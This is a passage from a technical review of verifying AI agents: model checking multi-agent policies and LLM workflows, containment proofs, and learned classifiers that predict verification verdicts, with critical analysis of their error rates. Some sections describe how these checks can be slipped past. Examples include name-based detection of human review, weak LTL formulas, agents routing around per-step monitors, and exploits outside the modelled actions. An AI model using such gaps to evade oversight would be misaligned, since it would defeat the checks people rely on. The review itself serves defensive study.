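| Gross | betting game | 23 agents, 100.7 million states; out of memory at 24 | 100 agents, 100 states, 296 s |
| Gross | end of a Pokémon battle, 2 agents | out of memory at 31.5 million states | 6,720 states, 401 s |
| Gross | full Pokémon battle, 2 agents | out of memory | no result after 24 hours |

The chain for 100 agents has only 100 states and 100 transitions. Each state has exactly one successor, so the whole system follows a single path, and checking it doesn't show that the tool can overcome the state explosion. The same tool could not handle two agents in a full Pokémon battle, where chance affects almost every move. Whether a system can be checked depends on how many different situations the policies can get into, and the number of agents is only a rough guide to that.

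In the dining philosophers task, agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs two forks to eat. The tool has to run a routine once for every possible joint action in every state. With 18 agents and two actions each, this takes 262,144 calls per state, so the computation needed to build each state still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

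A result obtained this way applies only to the trained networks that were checked, and it no longer holds if they are trained further. The networks must also choose actions based only on the current observation. If a policy samples its actions from a probability distribution, the tool replaces it with one that always takes the most probable action. A dangerous move that an agent makes one time in a hundred is then left out of the chain, so the checker can report a collision probability of zero for agents that do sometimes collide.

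Small additions to the system can also change the result of a check from safe to unsafe. In a dining philosophers task, three trained agents had no chance of failing, where failure meant reaching for the same fork or letting someone starve. When an attacker slightly altered what they observed, failure became certain. Gross and colleagues then added denoisers, networks that try to remove such alterations, but failure was now certain with or without an attack. The team could detect that the denoisers made a safe system fail only because they had included them in the model.

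The same procedure works for a language model if an encoder turns each state into a prompt and a parser turns the reply into an action. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, tested five small open models this way, one agent at a time. They fixed the random seeds so that a given prompt always produced the same reply. The result applies to the encoder, language model and parser together. In one taxi task, a model gave two unusable replies in a chain of six states. The parser can replace such replies with a default action, and a different default could have changed the result.

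One of the tasks is a slippery 4 × 4 grid with four holes. Four of the models fell into a hole with probability 0.96 or more, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth never fell. Its chain has four states and ten transitions, as it would if the model answered UP in every cell. Such an agent slides back and forth along the top row, where it starts and where there are no holes, so it satisfies the safety property but never reaches the goal.

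Current language models would play these games far better, but the check would still need a reply from the model for every state. The largest chain in the study had 691 states and took 11 minutes, but one reasoning model took more than four hours for 17 states. The agent's memory is a bigger obstacle than speed, because a deployed agent's next action depends on its whole conversation so far. Every different conversation is therefore a different state, and the number of possible conversations is enormous.

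### Solving constraints for agents with memory

Some neural agents with memory are small enough to analyse exactly. A recurrent network carries a set of numbers from step to step, so its action can depend on everything it has observed. Those numbers vary continuously, as do positions and speeds in the environment, so a checker cannot visit the states one by one. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) instead describes whole regions of states with linear inequalities.

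If the agents' networks are built from ReLU units, which compute max(0, x) and so are linear on either side of zero, the checker can use bounded model checking with linear inequalities in place of Boolean formulas. For each step of the networks and the environment, it adds a yes-or-no variable for which side of zero each unit's input is on. A solver then searches for values that violate the property.

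Because the solver is slow, the checker first tries a cheaper method that only tracks the lowest and highest value each quantity could take. Hosseini and colleagues illustrate the difference with a tiny network. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1 and may change at every step, and its memory z starts at 0:

- `y₁ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)`
- `y₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)`
- `new z = max(0, y₁ − y₂ + old z)`

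Since y₁ is at most 1 and y₂ at least 0, the faster method allows z to grow by 1 at every step. Its upper limit for z after three steps is 3, so it cannot prove that z stays below 2. In fact z stays at 0, because x₂ − x₁ is never larger than x₁ + x₂, and so y₁ never exceeds y₂. The faster method cannot detect this because it lets y₁ and y₂ vary independently. Any network it proves safe is safe, but it leaves some safe networks unproven, and the exact solver then has to check them.

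Properties over a fixed number of steps are decidable for these systems. Properties over unlimited time are undecidable in general, but searching for an invariant sometimes proves them. Hosseini and colleagues proved in under 12 seconds that one network with two layers of 16 units keeps a pole balanced on a cart forever. For a network with a single layer of 32 units, their method timed out after 10,000 seconds on two of the four angle limits they tried.

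The multi-agent test had two or four agents that must spread out over landmarks, each controlled by a network with two recurrent layers of 8 units. It covered at most nine time steps, and the running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. Some environments have physics that involves trigonometric functions. The method replaces these functions with piecewise-linear approximations, so a proof covers only the approximated physics. Nobody can yet verify a language model this way, because it has billions of parameters and these networks have only a few dozen units.

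### Checking the workflow around a language model

Many language-model agents run inside a framework, such as LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or Google ADK, that fixes which steps can follow which. The workflow is a graph whose nodes are steps, such as a call to a language model or tool, or a request for human approval. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) automatically extracts this graph from the program and checks it before the workflow runs.

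Agentproof checks for structural defects such as dead ends and unreachable exits. It can also test whether any path leads to a sensitive tool without going through a human node, by deleting the human nodes and checking whether the tool is still reachable. For rules about the order of events, it pairs the graph with a small automaton, much as an LTL checker does. When a check fails, it returns the offending path.

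Xavier and colleagues wrote 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes to test the tool. The tool found the structural defects in the five workflows that had them. Ten workflows had no human approval step. The tool also found a path on which an agent drafted an email without a later human review, which ten random runs of that workflow had missed. The team planted the defects, so these numbers don't measure how common such defects are in practice.

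The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on synthetic graphs with 5,000 nodes, which is fast because 5,000 states is tiny by the standards of model checking. The tool follows one path through the graph at a time, so the number of states does not multiply as it does when agents run side by side. But it treats two parallel branches as alternative paths and never interleaves their steps, so it cannot detect a race such as the one at the deployment lock.

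The check is sound within the graph, but it raises false alarms because it assumes that every branch is always possible. Suppose a workflow sends refunds above $500 to a human and tests the amount again before it pays. The graph contains a path on which the refund counts as small at the first test and large at the second. No real refund can take that path, but the checker will report any rule the path breaks. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often such false alarms occur.

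### Treating the language model as an oracle

The graph does not specify what the language model does when the program calls it. *AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) treats the language model as an oracle that may return anything, so at every call the formal model contains a step for each choice the language model could make.

Like an abstraction that only adds steps, this treatment is sound because the real reply is always among the permitted ones. If the formal model passes, no language model can break the property through this program, whether it is a weak model, a stronger successor or one that an attacker has taken over.

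The formal model also contains many runs that the real language model would never produce, and these cause false alarms. Suppose the prompt tells an agent to run tests before it deploys, but the program accepts a deployment either way. The oracle that stands in for the language model can skip the tests, so the checker reports a violation even if the real agent has never skipped them. The alarm is still useful because it shows where safety depends on the language model following its instructions. An engineer can remove it by making the program refuse untested deployments. False alarms about liveness properties are harder to remove. The oracle can answer "wait" forever, so the checker cannot prove that a deployment ever happens unless someone adds an assumption about the language model.

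Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, turn the oracle treatment into a proof about working software. They verified PocketFlow, a small agent framework, in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The argument has two parts:

1. An abstract machine specifies which effect each action may have in each state. Dafny proves that this machine obeys the safety policy for every possible sequence of actions.
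2. Dafny then proves that each step of the real program matches a step of the abstract machine, with the same action and a corresponding effect.

By induction, the real program also obeys the policy for every sequence of actions. Like the invariant for the repaired lock, the proof doesn't require listing the states. A framework that handles one request at a time could enforce the lock by refusing any request to deploy while another agent is deploying. The proof would hold for any number of agents, because it covers every sequence of requests, including every interleaving of requests from different agents.

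The guarantee depends on effect exclusivity, Moon and Varshney's term for the condition that everything the agent does to the outside world passes through the modelled actions. The proof does not cover an agent that can also reach the server through a flaw in the operating system. Moon and Varshney cite a Linux flaw called Copy Fail, which let programs gain extra privileges and went unnoticed for nearly a decade. The policy can refer only to actions, their arguments and the state of the system, so it can forbid an email to an unknown address but not a misleading email to a permitted one.

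The published test of AgentVerify analysed recorded runs after the fact. Such a check can be exact about a recorded run but does not cover unrecorded ones, so the test provides little evidence about this kind of exhaustive check. AgentVerify gave the right verdict on 13 of 15 synthetic scenarios, compared with 12 for the best alternative and 2 for a method that tried to verify the language model's outputs directly.

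### Translating a plan into a formal model

An agent's plan written in ordinary language has to be translated before a model checker can use it. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn each plan into a Kripke structure (a transition system with labels on its states but no action names on its steps) and to write the goal as an LTL formula. The model checker NuSMV then checked whether the plan reaches the goal. For comparison, the same language model also judged each plan directly.

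With GPT-5, checking the translated plans gave an F1 score of 96.3%. F1 combines precision, here the share of accepted plans that are valid, with recall, the share of valid plans that the checker accepts. The error rates in the table can be calculated from the published figures, though neither precision nor recall is itself a miss rate. The first two error columns cover only the plans that received a verdict.

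| Method | Invalid plans accepted | Valid plans rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, translation and NuSMV | 40% | 54% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o, direct judgement | 2.9% | 32% | none |
| GPT-5, translation and NuSMV | 0.7% | 6.7% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5, direct judgement | 0.5% | 0.4% | none |

GPT-5 made far fewer errors than GPT-4o with either method. Adding the exact checker, NuSMV, made the results worse for both language models because each translation was another chance to make a mistake. NuSMV itself added no errors, since it correctly checked each formal model it was given. The translation does give people something they can inspect, unlike a judgement alone. These plans were apparently simple enough for GPT-5 to judge without help, and the checker might improve results on longer or more intricate plans.

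Translation was much less reliable a short time ago. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, had the right meaning. The lowest figure is for GPT-4o and no longer reflects what models can do. The GPT-5 results cannot simply replace it, because Ramani and colleagues scored the final verdict, which can be right even when the translation is wrong. The property they checked was that the plan reaches its goal, so the results also do not show how well GPT-5 translates safety requirements.

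### Clean verdicts on unsafe systems

An error in translating a plan into a formal model is most dangerous when the model still passes the check. Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's formal models passed without fully reflecting the intent of the plan, and a user would have seen only that the plan passed.

A single wrong symbol can let a flawed system pass the check. If a translator writes F instead of G in the mutual-exclusion rule `G ¬(dA ∧ dB)`, the formula requires only that at some point the agents are not both deploying. That is true at the start, when both agents are idle, so the flawed lock passes. The formula is valid LTL, so no syntax check will catch the mistake.

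One of Agentproof's example policies, "deploy approval", reads `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, meaning that approval must eventually follow deployment. A workflow that deploys first and requests approval afterwards satisfies it. No finite run can violate this requirement, so Agentproof defines its automaton to report a violation only if a second deployment occurs before an approval. A workflow that deploys once and never requests approval therefore also passes. The separate search for paths that avoid every human would catch both workflows, provided that someone lists deployment as a sensitive tool.

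Checks that rely on names can also miss unsafe behaviour. Another example policy, `G !tool:drop_table`, forbids a tool called "drop_table", but an agent with a general tool for database commands can delete the same table without breaking the rule. For LangGraph workflows, Agentproof identifies human steps by looking for words such as "human" in their names. It could therefore mistake a language-model step called "humanize_reply" for human review and approve a path that no person reviews. The extractor recovered every node and edge in 27 test cases, but those used simplified stand-ins for real programs. Some frameworks also let agents change the graph while it runs, so the earlier result no longer applies.

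Engineers can test a specification as they would test a program. If a formula accepts the flawed lock as well as the repaired one, it does not express mutual exclusion. A rule of the form "whenever X happens, Y must hold" tests nothing if X never happens in the model. Moon and Varshney built both kinds of check into a pipeline in which language models write the specifications, along with an information barrier to prevent specifications that are true by construction. These checks catch specifications that are vacuous or too weak, but they cannot reveal a requirement that is missing altogether.

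### Long plans, late plans and several agents

Plan length matters little when an agent works alone. A fixed plan of 30 actions has only 31 positions, including the start, and a checker covers them instantly. But ten agents carrying out such plans side by side have 31^10 combined positions, or about 820 trillion. With plans of five actions each, they have about 60 million, which an ordinary search can cover. Any data the agents share multiplies these counts further.

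Many agents choose an action, observe the result and then choose the next, so there is no complete plan to translate beforehand. An engineer can either use the oracle treatment, which covers every possible plan, or monitor each action as it comes. Dantas and colleagues found monitoring to be the most mature approach among the 38 studies they reviewed, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

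Safety at each step also does not reliably predict the outcome of a whole task. Dantas and colleagues review a study of agents that carry out transactions with software tools, in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues rank enforcing safety over whole plans among the most important open problems. They give their lowest certainty rating to seven of the field's nine main claims, each of which rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

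Several agents can each have a correct plan and still fail when they act together. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a travel date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight booking. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books the flight for the 14th. Checking either agent alone would miss this error, because it comes from the timing of their actions.

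Khan modelled each operation as a read, a period in which the language model generates its output, and a write. A model checker found examples of four kinds of interaction fault with two agents and at most four operations, so even a very small joint model can reveal faults that separate checks miss. Khan also reproduced a real interaction fault in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, where one update silently overwrote another. In test sessions with GPT-4o, agents acted on stale data in 1%, 35% or 100% of cases, depending on the workload, but Khan designed the 1% and 100% workloads to give extreme results.

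Checking at the moment of writing whether the data has changed prevented the stale reads and added only about 8% to the number of tokens the language models processed on one workload. Locking the data for the whole operation also prevented stale reads, but multiplied the number of tokens by 1.6 to 2.3. The formal framework assumes that a language model always gives the same output for the same input, and its guarantees weaken where that is false.

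## Classifiers that predict a model checker's verdict

The most ambitious learned verifiers replace the model checker entirely. To build one, researchers generate many pairs of a system and a formula, label each pair with an exact checker's verdict, and train a classifier on most of them. They then test the classifier on the remaining pairs and measure how often its predictions match the checker's verdicts.

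The exact checker is slow but runs only during labelling, and each later prediction takes a small fraction of a second. The same method can produce test questions for general-purpose language models. *LTLBench* (2024) generates random graphs of events, adds an LTL formula to each, and uses NuSMV to compute the correct answers.

Training is very unlikely to produce a classifier that is always right. A network's running time grows only polynomially with the size of its input, so a network that never erred on compact descriptions would solve PSPACE problems in polynomial time, which few theorists believe is possible. Experiments can only establish how often the classifier errs and on which pairs.

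### Four hundred records and one error

In *Approximate LTL model checking*, Zhu, Wang and Fan (2018) describe their method as the first of its kind. They generated 25 random formulas and 25 random systems and had NuSMV check about 400 of the 625 possible pairs. They did this once with formulas of 25 symbols and once with formulas of 500. The systems were tiny, and the one they print has five states and eight transitions. They wrote each system as a string of digits and trained boosted trees to predict NuSMV's verdict. This method adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The accuracy was 98.4% for short formulas and 98.0% for long ones.

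In *Predicting the Results of LTL Model Checking using Multiple Machine Learning Algorithms*, Zhu, Xu and Wang (2019) then ran four other standard algorithms on the same data.

| Algorithm | Short formulas: test records | Accuracy | Long formulas: test records | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 50 | 98.0% | 47 | 97.9% |
| Decision tree | 49 | 98.0% | 35 | 97.1% |
| Logistic regression | 50 | 98.0% | 56 | 98.2% |
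| Nearest neighbours | 44 | 97.7% | 56 | 98.2% |

Every accuracy in this table corresponds to exactly one error, so the algorithms' accuracies differ only because their test sets differ in size. Even on a fair test, with one error in 56, the true error rate could be about 8%.

The test was not fair, because Zhu and colleagues report the best result they found for each algorithm after adjusting the share of records used for training and the random seed that decides which records go into the test set. Choosing the seed by its result amounts to choosing the test set after seeing the results. A classifier that errs on 10% of records makes at most one error on about 3% of random test sets of 50 records. A hundred such splits should therefore include about three with an accuracy of 98% or more. The seeds in the two studies range from 102 to 2,306, so there may have been a great many tries.

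The 400 pairs use only 25 formulas, so each formula occurs in about 16 pairs, as does each system. Almost every test pair therefore also combines a formula and a system that both appeared in training, though not together. If a long random formula holds in nearly all small systems or in nearly none, the classifier can score well by memorizing each formula's usual verdict. Such a score is weak evidence that the classifier would work on a new formula.

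Nearest neighbours had an accuracy of 98.2% on long formulas but a published AUC of 0.14, which is probably a mistake in the calculation. AUC, a common measure of how well a classifier ranks cases, is the chance that a random "yes" record gets a higher score than a random "no" record, so guessing gives 0.5. The classifier made only one error in 56 test records, so its AUC can be this low only if one of the classes contains a single record. But NuSMV answered "yes" for 141 of the 400 pairs, so about 20 of the 56 test records should be "yes", and one error would then leave the AUC at 0.95 or higher. If the AUC is wrong, the accuracy is less trustworthy too.

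Boosted trees were reportedly more than 8 million times faster than NuSMV on pairs with long formulas. NuSMV needed 227 seconds on average for those pairs, because the automaton for a 500-symbol formula can be huge even when the system has five states. This growth comes from the formula, and the experiments don't test the growth that comes from adding agents. The comparison also leaves out the time spent labelling the 400 pairs, which must have been about 25 hours of computing.

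*Experimental Study on CTL model checking using Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2019) reports accuracies of 98.8% and 98.7% for the two best algorithms, again consistent with one error each in about 80 records. There was hardly anything to speed up, because the exact checker, NuSMV, needed only 0.0147 seconds per pair and could check all 400 in about six seconds. Nearest neighbours took about 20 times as long. The pairs in this experiment were too easy to cause a state explosion, although *CTL Model Checking Based on Binary Classification of Machine Learning* (Zhu and Wu, 2022) presents the approach as a way to avoid one.

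### Joining the system and the formula in one graph

A string of digits hides the structure of a system from the classifier. Mukherjee, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *OCTAL*, instead used a graph neural network, a network that computes with nodes and the links between them. They describe each system as a Büchi automaton with labels on its transitions. Their method works as follows:

1. It makes a node for every state and every transition, and links each transition to the two states it connects.
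2. It writes the formula as a tree, with operators such as G at the branching points and basic facts such as dA ("agent A is deploying") at the leaves.
3. It links each leaf to every transition whose label mentions the same fact, which joins the two graphs.
4. Every node starts with a list of numbers that describes its type and content. In each of three rounds, the network updates every node's numbers using those of its neighbours.
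5. The network averages the numbers over all nodes, and a small classifier turns the average into a verdict.

The joined graph is about as large as the system and the formula combined. An exact checker has to build their product, which can be exponential in the length of the formula.

Mukherjee and colleagues trained and tested OCTAL on two sets of random formulas. "Short" has systems of up to 95 states, and "Diverse" has longer formulas and systems of up to 2,234 states. They also tested both trained versions on RERS19, a set built from the formulas of a 2019 verification competition. Overall accuracy was between 87% and 97%.

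They count "satisfied" as the positive class, so the miss rate has to be calculated from their precision and recall. On Diverse, 84.5% of the "satisfied" verdicts were right (the precision), and OCTAL recognised 88.7% of the satisfied pairs (the recall). Among 100 satisfied pairs, the 88.7 that it recognised therefore came with 88.7 × 0.155 / 0.845 = 16.3 wrong "satisfied" verdicts. If the test set also has 100 violating pairs, 16.3% of the violations were missed. In general, for balanced classes:

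`miss rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision`

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Missed violations | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | 96.6% | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| Diverse | Diverse | 86.7% | 16% | 11% |
| Short | RERS19 | 94.1% | 1.8% | 10% |
| Diverse | RERS19 | 94.2% | 9.2% | 2.4% |

The error rates in the table closely reproduce the published accuracies, so the classes must have been balanced or nearly balanced. On RERS19, the two versions of OCTAL have almost the same accuracy, but the slightly more accurate one misses five times as many violations as the other. The "false negative" rates that Mukherjee and colleagues report for RERS19, about 10% and under 3%, are rates of false alarms, not missed violations.

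In the first two rows, the test pairs also seem to have decided when training stopped, which probably makes those results slightly too good.

OCTAL is faster than an exact tool, but the time it takes to build the graphs removes most of the speedup. For all 1,798 pairs of RERS19, prediction took 0.27 seconds and building the graphs took another 6.3 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for the exact tool LTL3BA. With graph building included, the speedup is about 3 times on Short and RERS19 and 5 times on Diverse, rather than between 63 and 4,690 times for prediction alone.

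### What the labels measure

A classifier can reach high accuracy by learning something easier than model checking. This happened with the predecessor of OCTAL, which Mukherjee and Rompf (2021) presented in *A GNN Based Approach to LTL Model Checking*. They generated 5,000 formulas and used LTL3BA to build an automaton from each. They labelled a formula-automaton pair as satisfied if the automaton was built from that formula, and as violated otherwise.

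When all the violated pairs used the same formula, test accuracy was 98%, because the network only had to recognise that formula. With 100 different formulas among the violated pairs, accuracy was still 94%, but it fell to 75% with 500 and to 57% with 5,000, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy on the training pairs stayed above 90% throughout, so the network had memorised them. Mukherjee and Rompf call this a major drawback for anyone who wants to trust the method with safety-critical systems.

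The reported speedup of "up to 17 times" is the ratio of two hours for a single exact check to seven minutes for 10,000 predictions. Comparing one check with one prediction, the speedup is more than 100,000 times for formulas of 300 to 500 symbols. There is almost no speedup for formulas of under 50 symbols, because the exact tool takes about 50 milliseconds and the prediction about 42.

OCTAL handles varied formulas much better, but its systems also come from formulas, and its labels still depend on whether the system and formula match. Matching is stricter than satisfaction. A system satisfies a formula if the formula allows all the system's runs, even if the system lacks other runs that the formula allows. For example, a deployment lock that never lets anyone deploy satisfies mutual exclusion, but it lacks many of the runs that mutual exclusion allows. Training on matching pairs gives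 a classifier no examples of such systems. The classifier can also reject many mismatched pairs without reasoning about runs, because the formula and the system mention different facts.

OCTAL's test pairs seem to require little such reasoning. In the standard version, the graph does not record the direction of transitions, so two systems that differ only in the direction of one transition get the same verdict, even if only one is safe. When Mukherjee and colleagues added the direction, accuracy changed by only about one percentage point on each of the four tests.

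For the same reason, Mukherjee and colleagues' comparison of OCTAL with the teams in the 2019 competition is not valid. The top three teams solved 100%, 65% and 25% of the problems, and the paper concludes that OCTAL, which scored over 90%, beats the second and third. But OCTAL had a different task. It received systems that LTL3BA had built from the competition's formulas, and it had to tell matching pairs of system and formula from mismatched ones, which guessing would have gotten right half the time.

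### Small changes

Bugs are often small changes to a correct design, so a verifier has to detect small changes. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by randomly deleting transitions from systems that matched their formulas and labelling the results "violated". OCTAL was right on 83.6% of the system-formula pairs when they deleted 30% of the transitions, and on 79.4% when they deleted half. When they deleted all the transitions, it did no better than guessing, because the network had no links left for passing information within the system. Two simpler networks scored exactly 50% in every case.

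The labels in this test contradict the usual definition of model checking. Deleting a transition removes runs and never adds any, so if every run of the original system satisfies an LTL formula, every run of the reduced system does too. Repairing the deployment lock, for example, meant deleting the two of its 16 transitions that lead to a collision. The test therefore measures whether the network detects a difference between systems, but not whether it can identify which differences change the verdict.

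Mukherjee and colleagues report no results for deletions below 30%. They expect these cases to be very hard because the two graphs overlap so much that the network gives them similar numbers. The averaging in the last step makes this worse. In a system with 1,711 transitions, the most in Short, one altered transition is one node among more than 1,700 and barely changes the average. Yet a single extra transition can change the exact verdict by making an unsafe state reachable.

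They consider such small differences uncommon in practice, because different implementations of the same software usually differ more. That is plausible for programs written separately, but it describes bugs poorly. The two locks differ in only 12.5% of their transitions, and one wrong condition in a larger program changes a much smaller share.

### Contrastive neural model checking

The most developed successor, *Learning Representations Through Contrastive Neural Model Checking* (Krsmanovic, Ghanem and colleagues, 2025), takes circuits as input. It uses a compact text format that lists a circuit's logic gates and memory cells instead of its states.

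They also avoid running a model checker on every pair. A synthesis program called Strix builds a circuit that satisfies a given LTL formula, which gave them 295,665 satisfied pairs. For violations, they put many pairs in a batch and assume that each circuit violates the formulas of all the others. A batch of 128 pairs thus yields 16,256 presumed violations without running a model checker. About 4% of these assumptions are wrong.

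One network turns the circuit into a list of 1,024 numbers, and a second network does the same for the formula. Contrastive training adjusts the networks so that the two lists are similar if the circuit satisfies the formula and dissimilar if it doesn't. Krsmanovic and colleagues gave every circuit the same number of input and output wires, used or not, because a network could otherwise learn to match circuits and formulas by counting wires.

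The network works better as a search aid than as a verifier. Given a formula and 100 circuits, only one of which satisfied the formula, it ranked the right circuit first in 27% of cases and among the top ten in 58%. For the best competing method, the figures were 0% and 11%.

Krsmanovic and colleagues also trained the networks to predict the model checker's verdict, using about 97,000 labelled pairs, and tested them on 12,262 others. Without contrastive training, accuracy was 83.0%, with a miss rate of 22% if the classes were balanced. The weaker of two versions with contrastive training reached 84.5% accuracy and missed about 20%. The best version had an F1 score of 89.4%. If its recall exceeds its precision, as in the other two versions, its miss rate is between 11% and 24%.

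These rates are worse than OCTAL's, but the task is closer to real model checking and the test set is larger. The networks are also small by current standards. GPT-5 did well at judging Ramani and colleagues' simple plans, so a general-purpose model may predict verdicts better than these networks, though circuits could be harder for it.

### The limits of training labels

An exact model checker produces a label only if it finishes, so the classifier learns from systems small or simple enough to check. However, it is promoted mainly for its speed on systems too large or complex to check. Nobody knows the correct verdicts for those systems, so the classifier's accuracy on them cannot be measured by comparing its predictions with known verdicts.

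Some evidence suggests that accuracy falls slowly as systems grow. Mukherjee and colleagues trained OCTAL on Short and tested it on Diverse, whose largest systems have over 20 times as many states. It was 84.2% accurate, compared with 86.7% for the version trained on Diverse itself. This is encouraging, but an exact tool could still handle nearly all of Diverse. LTL3BA took 43 minutes for the whole set, with a limit of two minutes per pair. If it checked the pairs one at a time, at most 21 of the 6,107 can have hit the limit. Mukherjee and colleagues do not report OCTAL's accuracy on those pairs separately.

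The missing labels also bias the data. If researchers keep every pair that gets a verdict, the large systems in their data will mostly be unsafe, with mostly shallow violations, because a checker finds shallow violations much more easily than it proves safety. A classifier trained on these data could learn to predict that a system is unsafe just because it is large, and its training set would contain few of the deep violations that exact checkers struggle to find.

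Building systems with known answers provides labels without a search. Strix does this for satisfied pairs, but synthesis is harder than model checking, which limits the size of the circuits. Labels can also come from proofs and counterexamples that hold for any number of agents, such as those for the two locks. However, this method labels only those large systems that have a short proof or a short counterexample, and a classifier that is accurate on them may not be accurate on other large systems.

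### The case for using them anyway

Mukherjee and colleagues recommend OCTAL for early checks during software development and for less safety-critical systems, where an exact tool would take too long and the realistic alternative is testing alone. They do not intend it to replace exact checkers. A developer can run an exact checker afterwards on the few candidates OCTAL selects.

A team could reasonably use the classifier to sort designs by risk. Suppose the team has 1,000 designs, 100 of them unsafe, and the classifier makes errors at the same rates as on Diverse. It would flag about 84 of the unsafe designs and 102 of the safe ones. By examining these 186, the team would find most of the unsafe designs with less than a fifth of the work of examining all 1,000. About 16 of the 814 cleared designs would still be unsafe, or 2%, compared with 10% of the original set.

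OCTAL gives no counterexample for the designs it flags. Mukherjee and colleagues leave that to future work and suggest running a traditional checker whenever OCTAL answers "no". If the checker finishes, it would expose false alarms and show the developer what to repair. It would not catch missed violations, because OCTAL answers "yes" for those designs. Catching them would require checking the cleared designs as well, which is the work the classifier was meant to avoid.

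### Systems of several agents

No published experiment appears to test a verdict classifier on models of several interacting agents. OCTAL's design makes such a test difficult because someone has to write out the system's states before the network can process them. Mukherjee and Rompf concede that, for this reason, their approach only partly avoids the state explosion. The largest system in Diverse has 2,234 states, about the size of the deployment lock with seven agents. With 20 agents, the lock's graph would need 3.5 billion nodes for the states alone.

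A classifier that reads compact descriptions would avoid this problem. Two memory cells per agent are enough for the lock, so a circuit for 40 agents needs about 80, plus an input that selects which agent moves next. A convincing experiment would train a classifier on protocols for a few agents and test it on different protocols for more agents. It would include near-identical pairs such as the flawed and repaired locks.

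The nearest existing test is in *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026), which uses a variant of ATL to express whether a group of agents can enforce a goal with simple strategies. A simple strategy is a short list of rules of the form "if this condition holds, take this action". The language model Qwen3-32B received a description of the agents and the goal, and either proposed a strategy, which amounts to predicting "yes", or failed to find one. An exact checker then tested every proposal.

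The language model's accuracy was 92% across 1,411 cases. The checker rejected the proposed strategy in 41 cases. In another 72, the model produced no valid strategy, although a check without the simplicity limit indicated that one might exist. The 92% excludes 51 cases in which the reply was cut off at the length limit. Counting these as failures would lower the accuracy to about 89%.

The 41 rejected strategies do no harm, because the checker catches them. The 72 verdicts of "no strategy found" would matter more in a safety check. If the agents are a group of attackers trying to cause a breach, a failure to find a strategy looks like evidence of safety, and the checker has no strategy to test. Some of the 72 verdicts may still be correct, since the only winning strategies could be too complicated to count as simple. Aruta and colleagues guarantee only the positive answers, so "no strategy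 found" does not establish whether one exists.

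## Classifiers that judge states, plans and traces

Many people who run AI agents want to know something narrower than whether a whole design is safe, such as whether the system's present state can still lead to harm, whether a plan an agent has just proposed is acceptable, or which agent in a team has started to go wrong. Researchers have built learned verifiers for each question. Their test results range from no misses in thousands of cases to little better than guessing.

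### Sorting states by whether danger is within reach

*Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* (Phan, Paoletti and colleagues, 2018) deals with hybrid systems, which combine continuous change with sudden switches, such as a car whose cruise control moves between accelerating and braking. Whether such a system can reach an unsafe state is undecidable in general, even if it runs only for a limited time, so model checkers for these systems give approximate answers.

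They call a state positive if some run from it reaches an unsafe state within a fixed time. Model checking only has to determine whether any initial state is positive, while a state classifier has to sort all states. Their method works as follows:

1. It samples states that are not yet unsafe. If positive states are rare, it starts from unsafe states and runs the system backwards, which produces positive states without a search.
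2. A solver or a simulator labels each state.
3. A small network, with three hidden layers of 10 units each, trains on 20,000 labelled states. This takes between 2 and 19 seconds.
4. The network then classifies 10,000 fresh states, and its errors on these are the published result.

The trained network takes about a millisecond per state. Each network serves a single system, so it avoids the problem of states like (deploying, seen), which is dangerous in the flawed lock but harmless in the repaired one. But any change to the system requires new labels and new training.

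| System | Training samples | Accuracy | Misses as a share of all samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 20,000 | 99.98% | 0 |
| Cruise control | 20,000 | 99.98% | 0 |
| Quadcopter | 20,000 | 99.89% | 0.06% |
| Spiking neuron | 20,000 | 99.83% | 0.12% |
| Helicopter | 1,000,000 | 99.92% | 0.04% |
| Powertrain | 1,000,000 | 99.25% | 0.33% |

With only 20,000 training samples, the best classifiers were 98.5% accurate for the helicopter and 97.2% accurate for the powertrain.

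In the last column, Phan and colleagues divide the misses by all samples instead of by the unsafe ones, so the figures are not miss rates. On balanced data, where half the samples are unsafe, the miss rate is twice the printed figure. The neuron's 0.12% comes from balanced data, so its miss rate is 0.24%.

The powertrain's 0.33% should not be doubled, because its states were drawn uniformly. The share of positive states can instead be bounded using the errors of the study's weakest classifier, which copies the label of the nearest training state. On uniform powertrain samples, its misses made up 14.5% of all states and its false alarms 14.1%. At least 14.5% of the states were therefore positive and at least 14.1% were negative, so the 0.33% corresponds to missing between about 0.4% and 2.3% of the positive states.

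The error rate also depends on which states the classifier is tested on. Phan and colleagues also tested on states that the systems visit when they start from their usual initial states. With 20,000 training samples, half of them drawn in the same way, the powertrain classifier made no errors, probably because the difficult states seldom occur in practice. For cruise control, the error rate rose from 0.05% to 0.86%.

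None of the six benchmarks contains several interacting agents, but one experiment suggests how adding agents would affect a learned classifier. Phan and colleagues turned constants of the neuron model into inputs that could vary by up to 50% in either direction. With 110,000 training samples, misses rose from 0.2% of all samples when one constant varied to 1.5% when five did. The training set stayed the same size, although the input space grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Each added agent also brings new variables, so state explosion would mean that a learned classifier needs more and more training data.

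### Trading misses for false alarms

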